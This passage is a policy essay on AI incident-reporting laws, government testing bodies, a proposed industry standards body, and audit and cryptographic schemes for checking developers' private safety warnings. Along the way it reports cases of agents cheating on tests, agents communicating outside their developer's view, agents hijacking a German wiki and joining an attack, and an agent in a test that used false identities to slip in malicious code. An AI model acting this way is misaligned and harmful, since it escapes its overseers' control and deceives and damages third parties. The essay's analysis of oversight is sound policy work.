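California requires a developer that redacts a published document to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and to keep the full version for five years. A reader of a redacted biology evaluation should therefore at least learn whether the company was protecting the public or its trade secrets. However, the developer writes the explanation itself, and "trade secrets" is a broad category.

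SB 53's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A model trained with less is not covered, however capable it is. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which is a small amount for a company of that size.

The California law probably did not clearly require OpenAI to report the wiki. Most of the incidents it covers involve death or injury, and nobody was hurt. The rule on models that deceive their developers comes closer, because the agents exchanged messages where OpenAI apparently wasn't looking, in tests meant to measure something else. But it applies only if the deception points to a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A company lawyer could argue that cheating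 on a test falls well short of that. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that the US laws passed so far "wouldn't actually cover these events".

Even a reportable incident may never become public in detail. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services is to publish only an annual summary without names. This confidentiality gives developers less reason to hide incidents from the state, but California residents, like readers of the Forum's updates, may learn few details.

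The European rules are broader but no clearer about the wiki. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, quotes Article 55 of the Act, which requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

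Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026) counts misalignment among the incidents that developers must report. The Next Web reads the rules more narrowly, arguing that a dormant wiki full of agents' messages fits none of the code's categories well. The narrower reading seems right, because the Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes. A developer could therefore discover that its agents were evading its controls, stop them before they harmed anyone, and not have to report the incident to EU regulators.

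OpenAI filed a report with the European Commission. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that a Commission spokesperson confirmed the filing but would not say when it arrived. A report in June would suggest that OpenAI had been candid with regulators and silent only in public, while a report in September would suggest that the press had pushed it to file. The Commission knows which is true. According to act legal, the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one excuse for filing late.

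These laws have led to more public documents. OpenAI, for example, has published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet specific regulatory obligations. It covers hacking, weapons, harmful manipulation, loss of control and incident response. The framework describes how OpenAI intends to handle an incident, but not how many it has had or whether it warned a competitor about any of them.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills under consideration in Congress in December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, but only the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies.

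### Government as a confidential recipient

A government agency can review sensitive results without using them to build a competing model. In the United States, that agency is CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. Developers have voluntarily given it details of their models since the Biden administration. If CAISI tested models independently and published its conclusions, the public would need to see much less of the underlying evidence.

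CAISSI, the US centre for AI safety, has stopped publishing its findings on how safely particular systems performed. Congress began asking why in August, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The administration hired a director in April and dismissed him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later. The head of the centre's parent institute has been filling in since.

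CAISSI has also moved closer to the White House. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials there, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

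Critics fear that political appointees could soften a CAISI finding that embarrassed a favoured company. Others expect that being nearer to the president will bring the centre more money and attention. Both could happen. No public evidence shows that anyone has altered a result, but outsiders would have little chance of noticing while CAISI publishes nothing. The Associated Press compares the centre with the US road safety agency, which crash-tests cars and publishes the results. Carmakers and buyers who disagree with a score can challenge the test in public.

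The White House has meanwhile written separate rules, under an executive order of June 2026, for reviewing models with advanced hacking abilities before release. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) explains that security officials develop secret tests and a secret threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models exceed it. The government asks participating developers to give it such a model up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Nobody has published the criteria for choosing these partners.

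Officials finished the framework by their deadline of 1 August. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they classified the tests and thresholds but not the framework itself, yet the White House would not disclose the framework's contents. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. In early September, a coalition of more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. The coalition argued that secrecy strengthens the largest companies, *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) reports. The White House's previews had mostly not included smaller and open-source developers. The White House does not appear to have published the framework since.

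There is a good case for keeping the tests secret. If published, realistic hacking tasks could help attackers or end up in training data, and might reveal which weaknesses US intelligence agencies know about. Keeping the threshold secret also has some value, because a developer that knew it could release the one version of a model that happened to score just below it. But these reasons don't apply to the procedure. Telling a small company who makes the decision, how long it takes and whether the company can appeal would reveal nothing about how to break into a network. The coalition has the better argument about the framework, since officials chose not to classify it.

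The Federation of American Scientists raises another problem with the tests that publication wouldn't solve. The NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The Federation proposes that research centres such as MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory check the tests. These centres already have secure buildings and staff, and government contracts restrict their outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money. Officials would still make the final decision. Checking the tests could delay a review that lasts only 30 days, but the centres could do it before any particular model arrived.

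### SAFA and the financial regulator it copies

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that the United States create an organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before release. He wrote that industry would probably have to provide most of the funding, to pay for computing power and attract good researchers. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports. This work led to the plan for the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

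The three companies chose as their model the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for the US brokerage firms that pay for it. FINRA works partly because a public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it closely. The companies had wanted federal oversight for their own body too, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan AI safety body, The Information reports*. The Information reported in September that they were going ahead without that oversight.

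| | FINRA | SAFA, as reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to join | Almost every brokerage firm that deals with the US public | Undecided |
| Who approves the rules | The SEC, usually after inviting public comment | No government agency |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, and expulsion, which ends a firm's business with the public | Not announced |
| Where a punished firm can appeal | To the SEC, then to a federal court | Not announced |
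| Who inspects the body | The SEC, while GAO reports every three years on the SEC's supervision | No government agency |

SAFA would lack the power that makes FINRA effective and the supervision that makes that power acceptable. A federal appeals court linked the two in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), ruling that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. SAFA could avoid that problem by staying voluntary, but then, like the Forum, it could do little about a member that ignored it.

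李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese article based on The Information's reporting, gives the most detailed public account of SAFA's planned work. SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, specify how they should carry out their existing voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. The incident rules could help outsiders the most. If every member had to report agents that escape a test environment, even when no one was harmed, SAFA would fill the gap that OpenAI pointed to after the wiki.

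The working group had not decided whether SAFA would run tests itself. Some members thought CAISSI lacked the resources to test frontier models properly and wanted tests that would supplement its existing work. It was also unclear how the two would divide the work. Having both could be useful if they tested the same model separately and compared results, but much less useful if a developer could pick the easier one.

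The group's list of possible leaders, some of whom had not yet been approached, included the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, who directed science policy in the Biden White House. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI, were candidates for scientific adviser. Both know the subject as well as anyone, but Barnes's organisation might apply to SAFA for accreditation as an auditor, and Christiano would help set rules for a company whose foundation he helps govern. Because so few people have the right expertise, SAFA would need rules on conflicts of interest from the start.

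The three companies do not appear to have launched SAFA by early December. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made a new call that month for standards to keep people in control of AI, so OpenAI, at least, is still interested in the subject.

### Developers left outside

In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules but objects to who writes them and whose interests they protect. Cohere competes with all three of SAFA's founders for business customers, which gives Gomez an interest of his own but also makes Cohere likely to notice a barrier before others do.

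None of the founders appears to have answered Gomez directly. The plan offers a partial answer, since SAFA would assess only models above some level of capability, and a small company with a weaker model would have no tests to pay for. The Information's sources expected Meta and many developers of open-source models to fall outside the first round for that reason, although SAFA could include them later if their models became capable enough. However, SAFA itself would set the threshold. A company below it today could spend a year catching up and then face a test that its competitors had designed around their own products.

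Developers that publish their models' weights would find this especially hard. A company that sells access through its own servers can pass a test by adding filters, and tighten them if someone finds a jailbreak. Once a developer has published the weights, anyone can remove the filters, and the developer can't take the model back. A standard that gives credit for filters therefore favours SAFA's founders, while one that doesn't may fail most open models. The second may well be justified for a model that can help build a biological weapon. But developers that publish weights should have a say in that decision, and 李 reports that people in the industry worry SAFA would make it hard for these developers to take part.

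The Forum imposes no test on small developers, but it excludes them from its warnings. A start-up could therefore have to meet a standard based on years of private exchange between its rivals, without seeing any of the evidence. SAFA could reduce this disadvantage by publishing the reasons for each requirement and giving every developer it tests the same preparation material.

### The auditors in the White House accord

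SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House in September 2026. In December they agreed on deadlines. Each will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*. By the same day, each will set up an internal team to monitor its models' safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

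The auditors have no deadline. Each company will also hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due, so the auditor may start with nothing definite to audit against. The Associated Press reported that the administration had not said by November how it would monitor the companies. A company could therefore keep its promise by hiring an auditor in December and never sharing the report.

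Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed the accord and also belong to the Forum. The Forum's other two members, Amazon and Microsoft, have not signed. Nvidia and SpaceX have signed but are not Forum members. The new auditors could learn a good deal about the Forum's exchange if the companies gave permission, the auditors were free to compare notes, and the Forum's confidentiality rules let members show them what others had sent. Six members can send warnings along 6 × 5 = 30 routes, counting each direction separately. Auditors at the four companies would see both ends of 4 × 3 = 12 routes, so they could check whether a warning that Google says it sent to Meta arrived, and what Meta did next. They would see one end of another 16. Only the two routes between Amazon and Microsoft would be hidden from them entirely.

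How much an audit reveals also depends on its scope. After the Hugging Face attack, METR investigated what OpenAI's agents had done, without payment from OpenAI, and published a long report on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents, each meant to work alone, had found a way to communicate, and that 700 of them had joined the attack. But METR concentrated on 7 to 13 July and left out earlier incidents. The agents had last edited the German wiki on 2 July, before that period. Reuters told the public about the wiki nine days after METR's report appeared.

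METR did nothing wrong by studying one week thoroughly, and it stated the study's limits, but a reader of its report could still have concluded that the worst was now known. The Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) later asked why OpenAI had provided data for only a limited period, and whether it had refused any requests from METR or Redwood Research, the other organisation involved. An auditor under the accord could answer such questions in advance by publishing a list of what it asked for and what the company declined to provide.

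### Ways to make private sharing checkable

The Forum could begin by publishing the kind of yearly figures suggested earlier. Suppose it announced that members had sent 40 warnings, each to all five of the others, and that five of the six members had sent at least one. Recipients found the same flaw in their own models in 70 of the resulting 200 cases, and fixed 63 of these within a month. An outsider would learn from these invented figures that the exchange was active, that one member had sent no warnings, and that seven flaws had stayed open longer than a month.

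Such figures take little work to produce, and members can easily manipulate them. A company could report one jailbreak as ten warnings, or call a flaw fixed after blocking only one wording of the prompt that exploits it. The public would have no way to tell, so the figures would be much more credible if someone independent checked a sample.

The sample could be small. Suppose recipients mishandled 20 of the 200 cases, and an auditor picked 30 at random and examined them thoroughly. The chance of missing all 20 is (180/200) × (179/199) × … × (151/171), or about 3 percent. One auditor with a few technical assistants could check the sample in a few weeks, repeating each jailbreak to see whether it still worked. The Forum should not choose the sample, and preferably not the auditor either, since its members fund it. The research centres that the Federation of American Scientists suggests for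 the government's tests would also suit this job, and MITRE already holds competing airlines' data.

An audit of the exchange can't reveal a finding that was never shared there. If OpenAI told nobody about the wiki, the Forum's files won't mention it. To find such omissions, an auditor would have to select evaluations from a developer's own records and ask which results the developer had shared and why it had withheld the rest. That audit would be much more intrusive, but it would have had a fair chance of finding the 13,000 edits made to the German wiki in one week.

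A government observer could do some of this continuously. The nuclear regulator reads INPO's reports without publishing them, and an official with similar access to the Forum's exchange could tell Congress whether the members were taking it seriously. An observer would fit the Frontier Model Forum's stated mandate of sharing between industry, civil society and government. Companies would worry that what they told one another might lead to an investigation, which is partly why the Frontier Model Forum (2026) wants sharing kept separate from reporting. One solution would be to let the observer report totals and unrepaired dangers, but bar the government from using a shared warning as evidence against the company that sent it.

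CAISSI would be the natural choice, but not in its present state. It has no permanent head, reports informally to the White House and publishes nothing, so making it the observer would add one more confidential recipient without reassuring anyone. The UK AI Security Institute has been more open. When an agent in one of its own tests invented false identities and tried to trick the maintainers of a public software project into accepting malicious code, the institute published an account of the incident. But American companies might hesitate to let a foreign agency watch their exchange, and their government might object. Congress could get a similar result by requiring CAISSI to publish its findings, with dangerous details removed, and guaranteeing its director a fixed term.

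Delayed release would give the public the most, because people could eventually read the warnings themselves. Under the review dates suggested earlier, a member would have to publish an old warning or explain to the others why it was still too dangerous to release. Outsiders would need some assurance that nobody had rewritten a warning or written it afterwards, which a standard cryptographic method can provide. When a member shared a document, the Forum would add a long random number and run both through a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters. The Forum would publish the string that day. Nobody could work back from the string to the document, and the random number would prevent outsiders from testing guesses. When the member later released the document and the number, anyone could repeat the calculation, and the strings wouldn't match if even one comma had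 changed.

The published string proves that a document existed on a certain date, but not that anyone received it, so recipients would also have to sign for each warning. A member could still refuse to release an embarrassing document, but the public would see how many strings were past their review date. The scheme would take very little effort, and nobody would have to reveal a jailbreak that still works. If OpenAI did warn the other members about the wiki in June, a string published that month would let it prove that now.
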